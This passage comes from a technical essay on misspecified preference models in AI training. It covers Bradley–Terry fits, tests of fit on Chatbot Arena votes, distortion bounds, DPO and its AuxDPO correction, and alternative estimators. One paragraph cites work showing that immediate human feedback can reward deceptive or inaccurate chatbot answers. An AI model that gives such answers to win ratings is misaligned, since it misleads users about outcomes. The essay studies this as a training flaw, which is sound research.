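Repeated labels from the same people matter more. The calculation for X and Y assumed that each comparison came from a different person. If 100 people instead each compare X and Y 100 times, and each person's choices are independent given their own utilities, the standard error of the gap rises from 0.020 to 0.134, because the result depends heavily on how many of the 100 people belong to the minority. These 10,000 labels give about as much precision as 224 labels from different people, and the fit ranks Y first 34% of the time. As Breheny notes, the simple estimate of V assumes independent observations. Developers can correct it by adding up each person's slopes before squaring them, if they recorded who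 gave each label.

### Whether the pseudo-true value is worth estimating

The statistician David Freedman argued in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009, first published in 2006) that the sandwich variance is rarely much use. If the model is nearly correct, so are the usual standard errors. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may fix the variance, but the parameters are probably meaningless, except perhaps as descriptive statistics. Breheny quotes his remark that it is unclear why anyone should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter".

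King and Roberts (2015) argue in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix* that if a model is wrong enough for its classical and robust standard errors to differ, it takes considerable optimism to assume that nothing else in the analysis is biased.

In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) defend the practice by redefining a parameter as a summary that can be computed for almost any distribution of data. The model only suggests which summary to compute, so the pseudo-true value is the right target by definition. Their *Models as Approximations—Rejoinder* (Buja, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2019) lists reasons for keeping a model known to be false: the fault may not matter for the purpose at hand, users of the results may need something simple, or the researchers may have committed to the model before seeing the data. The rejoinder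 recommends interpreting the estimates as usual but adding the words "in the best approximating model".

Davison, Koch and Koh (2019), in *Comment*, disagree with this on both the target of inference and the case for the sandwich estimator when a model is moderately wrong.

For preference models, the reply is convincing when developers can say what the scores summarize and why they want that summary. If labelers see all pairs equally often, the pseudo-true scores rank answers by Borda count, which some designers would choose on purpose. A precise standard error is then worth having. The reply is much weaker when the mix of pairs depends on which answers some language model happened to produce. Buja and colleagues call a summary well-specified if it doesn't depend on where the observations fall, which for comparisons means which pairs labelers saw. By the theorem of Chen and colleagues, Bradley–Terry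 scores meet this criterion only when the model is true.

The reply also doesn't answer Freedman's objection in the case of X and Y. The fitted gap of 0.055 is a good summary of how often people choose X, but it is the wrong parameter for designers who want average utility.

### Two ways to detect a false model

V and J are equal when the model is true, so a difference between them is evidence that the model is false. Shalizi mentions that White's 1994 book on misspecification includes tests of this equality. Buja and colleagues test the equality one coefficient at a time, and in the Los Angeles data only the coefficient for industrial property had a statistically significant discrepancy. Davison and colleagues suggest that existing tests can be considerably more powerful.

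For comparisons, this kind of test has a bad blind spot. Subtracting a pair's contribution to J from its contribution to V leaves

(p − s)(1 − 2s),

which is zero whenever the model predicts 50%, however wrong that prediction is. In the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, the model predicts 50% for every pair. V and J are then exactly equal, and the usual and sandwich standard errors agree. A calibration check would also find nothing wrong if it grouped comparisons by predicted win rate. The model predicts 50% throughout, and with the answers in random order the first one does win half the time.

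In their second paper, Buja and colleagues propose the other method, which is to reweight the observations and refit the model. The weights may depend on the covariates but not on the outcomes. If the estimates change by more than sampling error can explain, the summary is misspecified. This would easily detect the cycle, since counting each comparison of A and B eight times would raise A's lead over B from 0 to about 1.08. Developers could run the same check on a reward model by giving more weight to, say, comparisons between long answers, though each refit of a large network takes time and money.

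### The test on Chatbot Arena votes

Xing's test on votes from Chatbot Arena is more direct. The full dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 language models. Xing dropped the 31% that were ties, kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, and took the largest group of models that those pairs connect. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. A Bradley–Terry model has 31 free parameters to fit the 74 win rates, so 43 independent cycle sums must be zero if the model is true.

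Estimated cycle sums are never exactly zero, because each win rate has sampling error. To find out how much cyclic structure would arise from noise alone, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model, used it to simulate 2,000 sets of votes with the same number of votes per pair, and measured the cyclic share of the log odds in each. The average share was 2.5%, and 95% of the simulated shares were below 3.5%. The share in the real votes was 4.2% (p = 0.008).

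A likelihood-ratio test also gave evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. Its statistic is twice the difference in total log-likelihood between a model with a separate win rate for each pair and the Bradley–Terry model. The statistic was 70.6, compared with an expected average of about 43 if the Bradley–Terry model were true (p = 0.007).

The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side. The p-value rose to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the excess was no longer significant when Xing also included pairs with few comparisons. Xing suggests that the ties diluted the evidence, since counting them this way pulls every log odds toward zero. That is plausible, but the rejection still depends partly on a decision to discard nearly a third of the votes.

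The misfit is therefore probably real but small. Using one score per model loses 0.0034 bits per vote, compared with the one bit in a fair coin flip. Some of that loss is noise. The statistic would average 43 if the model were true, and subtracting this leaves 27.6, or about 0.0013 bits per vote. For win rates near 50%, a loss of that size corresponds to predictions that are typically off by about 2 percentage points. In the example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 90%, the predictions were off by 13.6 points.

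The p-value depends on the number of votes as well as the size of the misfit. If the misfit is 0.0013 bits, the expected statistic is about 43 plus 0.0018 for each vote. With 1,500 votes it would be about 46, which is too close to 43 to detect a misfit because chance moves the statistic by about 9. With 1.5 million votes it would be about 2,800, and the test would overwhelmingly reject the model even though the model was no worse. Since hardly anyone expects a preference model to be exactly true, the estimated size of the misfit is more informative than the rejection.

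In a league table, an error of 2 points matters mainly between models that are nearly tied, where it can change their order. In the earlier example with win rates of 52%, 52% and 62%, the fit lost only 0.005 bits per comparison but still put the wrong answer first.

Xing's test also does not show that reward models fit equally well. Its items are whole language models, and each win rate averages over many prompts and voters, so cycles that run in opposite directions on different prompts would cancel. The test covers only the pairs that the platform chose to show.

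### Datasets too sparse to test

Xing's test works because many pairs of models share opponents and have at least 100 votes each. In typical reward-modeling data, however, most answers appear in only one comparison, so there are no cycles to test, and each pair may have only one label.

Developers can still test whether the network's shared scoring function predicts new labels well. These tests are harder to interpret, because an error could come from the network, from its training or from preferences that no scores can fit. They may also miss many violations of the model's assumptions. Buja and colleagues cite a result by Enno Mammen that, in models with many covariates, the residuals tend to look consistent with the model's assumptions even when those assumptions are false. The language model LLaMA 7B represents a prompt and answer with 4,096 features, according to Liu and colleagues.

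Developers would learn more from a small experiment designed to detect misfit. They could choose sets of three answers to the same prompt and collect many labels on all three pairs. A test at the 5% level would need about 80 labels in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the misfit in the 60%, 60% and 90% example, and about 1,200 in the 52%, 52% and 62% example.

### Faults that no test of fit can detect

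Every test of fit compares the model's predictions with labels. A model passes if its scores reproduce the win rate of every pair in the data, whatever those scores mean. A model that fits perfectly can still have any of at least three serious faults.

A shared default, such as a liking for a familiar format, can leave every cycle sum at zero and still rank the worse answer first. Detecting it requires a different kind of evidence, such as an experiment that changes how carefully people read, rather than more labels of the same kind.

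The divided population in the example of X and Y produces the same labels as one in which everyone slightly prefers X. A test at the 5% level would therefore reject the model equally often in both populations, even though the fitted model ranks X and Y correctly only in the second.

A test of fit can't detect errors on pairs that nobody compared. In the earlier example, where A beats B and B beats C, each 70% of the time, suppose no labeler ever sees A with C. The scores fit both observed win rates exactly and predict that A beats C 84% of the time, but they would fit the existing labels just as well if the true rate were 40%. Developers can detect this error by collecting labels on A and C, but they first have to notice that the pair is missing. The network's output doesn't show this, because the network scores any answer it receives.

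## What happens when a policy is trained on the fitted scores

A preference model can fit well on average and still train a bad policy. Its error is averaged over the comparisons in the data, but reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward the answers with the highest scores. If the model ranks even one pair of answers in the wrong order, the policy can learn to give users the worse one.

### How a near-tie becomes a single answer

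If the policy can represent any distribution over answers, the one that maximizes average reward minus λ times the KL divergence is

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting model and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

In an earlier example, A beats B and C 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The fitted scores are 0.29 for A, 0.44 for B and −0.73 for C, while the average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. Suppose the starting model gives each answer a third of the time.

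| λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.60 |
| 1 | 40% | 46% | 14% | 3.96 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 54% | 5% | 4.06 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 81% | 0% | 3.41 |
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 2.80 |

With a strong penalty, training mainly removes C, which the scores correctly rank last, and average utility rises. With a weaker penalty, training also shifts the policy from A to B, and average utility ends up lower than before training.

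Giving A and B equal scores would have raised the fit's average KL divergence only from 0.048 to 0.049, as shown earlier. The policy would then have approached an even split between A and B, with an average utility of 4.4. A difference of 0.001 in the fit therefore leads to a loss of 1.6 units of utility.

The problem gets worse as the number of possible answers grows. If a reward model badly overrates one of 1,000 answers and labelers see all pairs equally often, only 0.2% of comparisons involve that answer. A policy trained with a weak penalty may still give it every time.

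### What the KL penalty limits

By the formula above, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is the first answer's score minus the second's. B's odds against A rise by a factor of 1.3 when λ is 0.5 and 4.3 when λ is 0.1. The penalty limits the shift, but the shift is toward B at every λ.

The penalty also limits improvement. At λ = 0.5 the policy reaches an average utility of 4.06, but a policy trained on the true average utilities could reach about 4.85 at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

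The strength of a given λ depends on the scale of the scores. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, halving labelers' attention to every pair halves the scores, which has the same effect on the policy as doubling λ.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a training method can lose in the worst case. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had. The definition assumes that

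- each person's utility for each answer is between 0 and 1;
- each person picks i over j with probability σ(β(u(i) − u(j))), with the same steepness β for everyone;
- the number of people who supply comparisons grows without limit;
- the method and the best policy must both stay within the same KL divergence of the starting model.

A method's distortion is the largest ratio over all populations and starting models. At β = 5, someone picks an answer with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

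The earlier population with answers X and Y fits these assumptions at β = 5. The 70% who mildly prefer X assign it a utility of 0.2 and Y a utility of 0. The other 30% assign Y a utility of 1 and X a utility of 0. X wins 51.4% of comparisons, so without a KL limit the trained policy always gives X, for an average utility of 0.14. Always giving Y would achieve an average of 0.30, so the ratio of the two averages is 2.1.

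No method can avoid such losses entirely. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person provides one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

F = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. At β = 5, F is 2.5 × 1.0067/0.9933, or about 2.5.

The proof considers one good answer among many worse ones. At β = 5, for example, 2.5% of people could give the good answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while everyone else gives the good answer 0 and all the others 0.01. Every pair then has a win rate of 50%, so the labels don't show which answer is the good one. Its average utility is 0.025, compared with 0.010 for each of the others.

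A large ratio does not always mean a large loss, since the gap here is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. But if the majority's utility for the other answers is 0.2 and the minority is 32% of people, the win rates are again 50%, the ratio is 2.3 and the gap is 0.18.

The ratio also depends on where each person's utility scale starts, which comparisons cannot determine. Suppose the people who mildly prefer X have a utility of 1 for X and 0.8 for Y, instead of 0.2 and 0. They make the same choices, and a policy that always gives X still loses 0.16 on average, but the ratio falls from 2.1 to 1.2.

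### Bounds for reward-model training

The table gives the worst cases that Gölz and colleagues derive.

| Method | Worst-case distortion | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least F | At least 2.5 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | F | 2.5 |
| Reward-model training, no KL limit, answers drawn independently | Above F, at most F² | 3.5 to 6.4 |
| Reward-model training with a KL limit | Can grow exponentially with β | At least 3.5 |
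| Reward-model training, answers in a pair drawn jointly | No upper limit | No upper limit |

Without a KL limit, a policy trained on a reward model gives the answer with the highest weighted Borda count. This keeps the loss bounded, because an answer can't win often against typical opponents unless enough people get some utility from it.

A KL limit removes that protection. Gölz and colleagues show this with three kinds of answer, a, b and c. Suppose β is 10, and about one person in 2,200 assigns a utility of 0 to a, 1 to b and 0 to c. Everyone else assigns 0.1 to a, 0 to b and 1 to c. If c is more than about 3,100 times as common in the comparisons as each of the others, the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how often they beat c. Both nearly always lose to c, but b's few supporters give it slightly more wins, so b scores higher than a.

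This would be harmless if the policy could give c, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But suppose the starting model almost never gives c and splits its answers evenly between a and b. A KL limit of 1 lets the policy shift almost all of a's probability to b, but not to c. As the starting model's probability of c goes to zero, the distortion approaches 220, because a has 220 times the average utility of b.

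The example works only if people almost never misjudge a large difference and the comparisons almost never include the answers the model gives. At β = 5, the same construction gives a ratio of about 3, and c only has to be about 18 times as common as each of the others.

If developers choose the two answers in a pair jointly, distortion has no upper limit at any β. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as reward-model training when the policy can represent any distribution.

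### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy on win rates, without giving each answer a score. It treats training as a game between two policies. Each produces an answer, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer minus the probability that they prefer the other's. The method looks for a policy that no permitted rival can beat more than half the time. Such a policy always exists, although it may have to choose randomly among several answers.

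With no KL limit, the Nash policy always gives A if A beats each of B and C 60% of the time. If the three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next 80% of the time, the policy gives each answer a third of the time.

The proof that its distortion is at most F uses the shape of the logistic curve. The curve is steepest at zero, where the win rate rises by 1/4 for each unit of log odds. Its average slope from 0 to β is

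ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β,

which is 0.099 at β = 5. The argument then has three steps:

1. If someone's utilities for two answers are u and v, the probability that they pick the first is at most 1/2 + β(u/4 − ℓv).
2. Averaging over people and answers, the Nash policy's win rate against the best permitted policy is at most 1/2 + β(U/4 − ℓU*), where U and U* are the average utilities of the two policies.
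3. That win rate is at least 1/2, because no permitted policy beats the Nash policy. So U/4 is at least ℓU*, and U*/U is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals F.

The proof does not use the shares w_ij, so the guarantee holds for any mix of pairs, as long as labelers see every pair often enough to estimate its win rate. It also holds for any starting model and any KL limit.

With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee lower distortion than Nash learning, but Nash learning can still produce a bad policy. In the example with X and Y, it produces a policy that always gives X, as reward-model training does.

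Developers normally use a KL penalty rather than a fixed limit. Halpern and colleagues explain that the guarantee then compares the trained policy only with policies that are no farther from the starting model than it is. Gölz and colleagues point out that this benchmark is weak because a method that always returned the starting model would have a distortion of 1.

### How far ordinary cases are from the worst

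The exponential bound depends on a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, reexamines reward-model training with clipped rewards, where extreme scores are cut off before the policy is trained. According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), Oko and colleagues show that the worst-case distortion grows only in proportion to β if both answers in each pair are drawn independently from the starting model. Nash learning has the same rate, up to a constant factor.

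Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion on real ratings from 3,369 people, who had each rated four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison for each person in the training data, and tested the learned policies on other people. They calculated distortion for the whole population and for five overlapping groups, such as people with children.

At β = 4, Nash learning's distortion in the group it served worst averaged 1.27. F is 2.07 at that β, although F is a guarantee for the whole population and not for each group. When people always picked the coffee they rated higher, F was infinite, but the measured distortion was 1.28.

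Nash learning raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups. Serving the four coffees at random gave a worst-group distortion of 1.12. The study shows that real disagreement can be far from the worst case, but it did not test reward-model training, and opinions about four coffees may be much less divided than opinions about chatbot answers.

### When the policy cannot express the true rewards

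So far, the losses have come from disagreement between people, which violates premise 1 or premise 4 of the argument from consistency. Training can also fail when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the true scores are the intended quantity. This happens if the fitted class of score functions does not contain the true scores, which violates premise 2.

Direct preference optimization is especially exposed to this problem. Solving the formula for the trained policy for the reward gives

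r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant.

The method uses the first term as the score. If the policy can represent every distribution over answers, it can express every reward. A real language model has far fewer parameters than possible answers, so it can express only some rewards.

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that direct preference optimization minimizes the same weighted KL divergence as reward-model training, but only over the rewards that the policy can express. As with a reward model, the limit depends on which pairs labelers compared.

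In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third.

Let s = λθ. Up to a constant, the policy can express only rewards of the form s, −s and 0. It can't raise the first two answers together above the third, as the true rewards require. The slope of the loss at s = 0 is

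0.462 w₁₂ − 0.231 w₁₃ + 0.381 w₂₃.

The first and last terms push s below zero, toward the second answer. The middle term pushes it above zero, because the first answer beats the third 73% of the time and the policy can reflect this only by raising s. If the other two pairs have equal shares of the comparisons, the middle term outweighs the other two when the pair of the first and third answers makes up more than about 65% of them.

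| Share of comparisons between first and third answers | First answer | Second answer (best) | Third answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| One third | 20% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| 80% | 44% | 24% | 32% | 1.91 |

The last two rows use λ = 1 and unlimited labels. With an 80% share, training makes the best answer less likely and leaves the policy worse than it started, even though every label follows the Bradley–Terry model.

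Reinforcement learning with the true rewards would not have this problem, even with the same one-parameter policy. The starting policy is always available and has zero penalty, so the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty must have an average reward at least as high as the starting policy's. But this advantage depends on an accurate reward model, and a reward model that is too simple has the same projection problem.

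### A correction with extra parameters

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the score of each answer in the training data. The offsets are meant to account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. Without restrictions, they could fit every label by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO is therefore designed to allow only offsets that, to a first approximation, wouldn't change the policy if they were added to the rewards in reinforcement learning.

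In the three-answer example, the first two answers must then have the same offset, d. With the third answer's score fixed at 0, the scores are s + d, −s + d and 0. Setting s = −0.5 and d = 1.5 gives 1, 2 and 0, which match the true reward gaps exactly. All three win rates now fit, so the mix of pairs no longer matters. With λ = 1, the policy gives the best answer 51% of the time.

AuxDPO improved on direct preference optimization in all 12 comparisons, which covered three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks and two sources of training data. The measure was how often a model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

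They also measured how often Llama 3.1 8B answered questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects:

| Training data | Before training | Direct preference optimization | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| Part of MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 52.0% |

After training on UltraFeedback, direct preference optimization lowered accuracy in some subjects, including law and history, while AuxDPO raised it in both.

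AuxDPO's advantage was also marked when only a small part of the model was trained, as one would expect if the policy's limited flexibility were the problem. But these results don't establish that AuxDPO works in large models by compensating for limited flexibility. A model with billions of trainable parameters can probably adjust its scores for all the training answers independently, at least locally, in which case the exact restriction would leave no room for offsets. For large models, AuxDPO only penalizes violations of the restriction in each batch, so some of the gain may come from another effect of the extra parameters.

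Even if AuxDPO removes this misspecification completely, it only brings training closer to reinforcement learning on the scores that produced the labels. It cannot help if no such scores exist or if they reward the wrong thing.

### The objection that such training works

Training on human preferences has helped to produce chatbots that more than a billion people use, so the failures described here may be rare or minor. Xiao and colleagues attribute the chatbots' success to how developers collect labels. A simpler explanation is that much of the benefit may come from avoiding answers that almost everyone dislikes, such as C in the first example. Scores from a false model can still rank those answers last, and a KL penalty can stop training before the order of the best answers matters much.

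Practical success is therefore good evidence that misspecification does not usually ruin a policy. It is consistent with the small misfit in Chatbot Arena votes and the moderate distortion in the coffee study. It is weaker evidence about how the scores rank the best answers, partly because a finished chatbot's quality also comes from pretraining, instruction tuning and training on tasks with checkable answers.

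Success also usually means improvement over an earlier model, whereas distortion compares a policy with the best one available. At λ = 0.5 in the first example, training raises average utility from 3.60 to 4.06, which developers would rightly count as a success. They could not tell from the labels that 4.85 was possible.

A harmful change can look like an improvement in evaluations that use the same kind of comparison. Suppose developers train the policy until it always gives B, and then ask people to compare its answers with the starting model's. B wins 40% of the time against A, 50% against B and 90% against C. People therefore prefer the trained policy 60% of the time, but average utility falls from 3.6 to 2.8. A policy that always gave A would have an average utility of 6 but would win only 57% of the time.

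Tests with checkable answers avoid this circularity, but they cover only questions that have a correct answer. Another option is to collect feedback after people have seen the consequences of an answer. *RLHS* (2025) argues that immediate feedback can reward deceptive or inaccurate answers, because users rate an interaction by the outcome they expect. Its method shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback. In its experiments, models trained this way served users' underlying utility better than models trained on immediate feedback.

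## Other estimators and what they converge to

Developers who don't want what a Bradley–Terry fit converges to can change the loss, the model or the data they collect, and each change gives a different limit. Anonymous single labels don't determine average utility, so a method that uses only such labels must assume something about how people disagree in order to recover it.

### The sign estimator

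The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues keeps one score per answer but replaces the log-likelihood with a count of the labels in which the lower-scoring answer won. With unlimited data, the loss on each pair is w_ij times the win rate of the lower-scoring answer, so the loss on any pair is smallest when the majority's preferred answer has the higher score.

In the example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 90%, if the three pairs are sampled equally, the order A, B, C contradicts 30% of labels and the order B, A, C contradicts 37%. The sign estimator therefore ranks A first, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. The order A, B, C also matches the majority preference on each pair, so changing how often each pair is sampled doesn't change the sign estimator's ranking, as long as labelers see all three pairs.

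When disagreement is symmetric, the majority prefers the option with higher average utility. To prove this, suppose i's average utility exceeds j's by t, and each person's own gap is t + e, where e and −e have the same distribution. The win rate is then g(t) = E[σ(t + e)], which increases with t. Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), symmetry gives g(0) = 1 − g(0), so g(0) = 1/2. The win rate is therefore above 50% exactly when t is above zero.

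Under this condition, ranking answers by average utility agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, so the sign estimator converges to that ranking. Normally distributed preferences, a standard assumption in economics, satisfy the condition.

Aouad and colleagues state the symmetry condition for each answer separately, but their proof requires it for the difference in utility between two answers. Suppose the utilities of three equal-sized groups deviate from the average by −1, 0 and 1 on answer A, and by 0, 1 and −1 on answer B. Each set of deviations is symmetric, but the deviations of the difference are −1, −1 and 2. If A's average utility is 0.1 higher than B's, A wins only 49% of the time.

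The sign estimator does worse when the population is lopsided. In the earlier example where a majority mildly prefers X and a minority firmly prefers Y, it ranks X first even though Y's average utility is 0.8 higher. With only two answers, it always gives the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit. In the earlier example with three summary lengths, it also ranks the medium summary first, because medium narrowly wins both of its comparisons. If the majorities form a cycle, the estimator converges to the ordering that contradicts the fewest labels, which again depends on the mix of pairs.

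The method has drawbacks even when its assumption holds. The labels determine the order of the scores but not their scale, because doubling every score doesn't change which comparisons the model gets wrong. Developers therefore have to retune the KL penalty λ. When utility is a weighted sum of features, the error in the direction of the fitted weights shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for maximum likelihood under a correct model. The n^(−1/3) rate is still much better than the rates of methods that estimate the whole distribution of preferences, which usually get worse with every added feature.

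Minimizing the count exactly is also intractable in general, so Aouad and colleagues approximate it with a smooth curve that they sharpen during training. They can't use the usual convex substitutes, because the logistic loss is one of them and would lead back to the Bradley–Terry limit.

In their simulation of 200 people, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the fitted and true average weights from 63° to about 41°. Disagreement with average utility fell from 11.6% to 8.2% of pairs, and from 18.2% to 11.2% when they widened the spread of preferences. They had not made the population symmetric, so the method can help when its symmetry assumption is only roughly true. Sorting labelers into two groups and fitting a model to each also beat the standard fit, but by less. Three or five groups did worse than two.

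### Fitting a spread of utilities

Distributional preference learning, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, gives each answer a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. In the mean-and-variance version, answer i has a normal distribution with mean m_i and standard deviation s_i, and

p_ij = Φ((m_i − m_j)/√(s_i² + s_j²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The categorical version assigns probabilities to a fixed grid of utility values. Developers fit either one by maximum likelihood. Both assume that each label compares two independent draws, one per answer, and that the higher draw wins.

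If that assumption is true, the fitted win rates converge to the true ones, but average utility may remain undetermined. The categorical version can reproduce the win rates of 60%, 60% and 90% exactly with the utilities from the earlier example, in which A is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. But a label shows only which draw was higher, so changing A's 10 to a 4 leaves every win rate the same while lowering A's mean from 6 to 2.4, below B's 2.8. The labels therefore cannot determine whether A or B has the higher average utility.

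If the assumption is false, the fit converges to the closest model in KL divergence, which can be misleading in new ways. In the cycle where each answer beats the next 80% of the time, the mean-and-variance version can fit the pair A and B perfectly while giving C an enormous spread, so that it predicts about 50% for any comparison with C. The average loss is 0.629, compared with 0.693 for a three-way tie. Giving A or B the enormous spread would fit equally well, so chance in training may determine which answer looks controversial.

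To measure how much hidden context affects a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compute

r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average of the variances),

taken over all the answers. A value near 1 indicates that the answers themselves account for most of the variation in utility. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the mean-and-variance version gave 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions therefore detected the mixing of instructions without any record of which label followed which instruction. Their values differ so much that comparisons make sense only within one version.

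A low r² can have several causes, and it does not distinguish between them. One person's random mistakes widen the fitted distributions, just as disagreement between people does. The measure also falls when the answers in a dataset are closer in quality, because the means then vary less.

Nor does the fitted spread determine how to rank the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest examining answers with a wide spread by hand, or ranking cautiously by a low quantile of each distribution. They tested the 1% quantile on the prompts designed to elicit harmful answers:

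| Model trained on the combined labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with labelers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from the cautious ranking, since both versions did worse than the standard model when they ranked responses by their means. Caution suits harmful requests, where a wide spread is a warning, but it could be wrong for information about the Pell Grant, where the spread comes from a minority who badly need the answer.

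### Models that can express cycles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each answer a vector instead of a score. In the simplest case, answer i has two coordinates, x_i and y_i, and the log odds that i beats j are

x_i y_j − y_i x_j.

Swapping the answers reverses the sign, as it should for log odds. If every y equals 1, the formula reduces to x_i − x_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model. The formula equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from i to j, so it can represent cycles. For example, three vectors of squared length 1.6, placed 120 degrees apart, give log odds of 1.39 for each step around the cycle, which correspond to the 80% win rates.

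Larger models add up several such terms. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n coordinates per answer can reproduce any table of log odds among n answers. With that many coordinates, the model cannot be misspecified for a fixed list of answers, and maximum likelihood is consistent for the win rates of all the pairs that labelers see. The network processes each answer only once, whereas a model that takes two answers together as input must process every pair.

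Zhang and colleagues' model predicted 100% of the preferences in sets of comparisons they built to be cyclic, while a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted 50% to 63%. On RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, the best version of their model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter network, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

Real models use a small, fixed number of coordinates, so they cannot represent some preferences. With two coordinates, i beats j when j's direction lies less than 180 degrees counterclockwise from i's. If one answer beats all the others, their directions all lie within one half-circle, so they form a ranking and cannot form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed number of coordinates, there is a cycle for which no answer can beat every member. They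 add a Bradley–Terry score to the vector formula, so that an answer with a high enough score can beat every member of any cycle.

Even perfect predictions of win rates don't determine which answer a chatbot should give. Zhang and colleagues train the policy to maximize its average log odds of beating an opponent, usually the starting model, minus a KL penalty. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. If the opponent gives each answer a third of the time, B's average log odds are 0.60 and A's are 0.27, so B ranks first. If the opponent never gives C, A ranks first. Nash learning would choose A in either case. All of these rules can use the same perfectly fitted model, and none is sure to recover average utility.

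Zhang and colleagues also trained policies for three rounds with each kind of preference model. In all four setups, the policies trained on the vector model ended with higher win rates against GPT-4-turbo than those trained on Bradley–Terry scores. But they wrote longer answers, and their win rates were lower after a correction for length.

### Several comparisons from the same person

Two labels from the same person allow a correction to the Bradley–Terry fit. Let m be the average utility gap between two answers and V the variance of that gap across people. Shirali and colleagues approximate the pooled win rate as

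σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic curve. A Bradley–Terry fit ignores the second term. If each person judges the same pair twice, independently, the labels also reveal how much people's individual win rates vary. That variance is roughly σ′(m)² V, which gives a second equation, so developers can solve for both m and V.

The correction works well when disagreement is moderate. If half of people favor A over B by 2 and the other half are indifferent, the average gap is 1. The uncorrected estimate is 0.80, and the corrected estimate, which is the nearest solution of the two equations, is 1.01. But for X and Y, the correction moves the estimate from 0.055 to 0.10, slightly farther from the true gap of −0.8, because the approximation assumes that people's gaps are close to the average and the firm minority's gaps are far from it.

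Developers can recover the average utility gap exactly if they know all the types of labeler and every type judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues keep only the unanimous verdicts from panels with one member of each type. The odds of a unanimous vote for i over a unanimous vote for j are the product of the members' individual odds, so the log odds equal the sum of their utility gaps. Dividing that sum by the size of the panel gives the average gap.

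Unanimity can be very rare. A panel of seven people who favor X by 1 and three who favor Y by 5 would agree about once in 10,000 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no consistent loss that trains the policy directly can use the comparisons on which the panel disagrees. In an experiment with three simulated types who wanted different lengths, a reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with average utility on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for the standard method. Developers could use all the labels by fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the scores. But if a group treated as one type contains people who disagree, pooling their labels biases that group's scores.

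Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, avoid types altogether. They assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with bounded utilities and a known steepness β, the same for everyone, and that repeated choices are independent. Their method uses the identity

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ [p^k − (1 − p)^k]/k,

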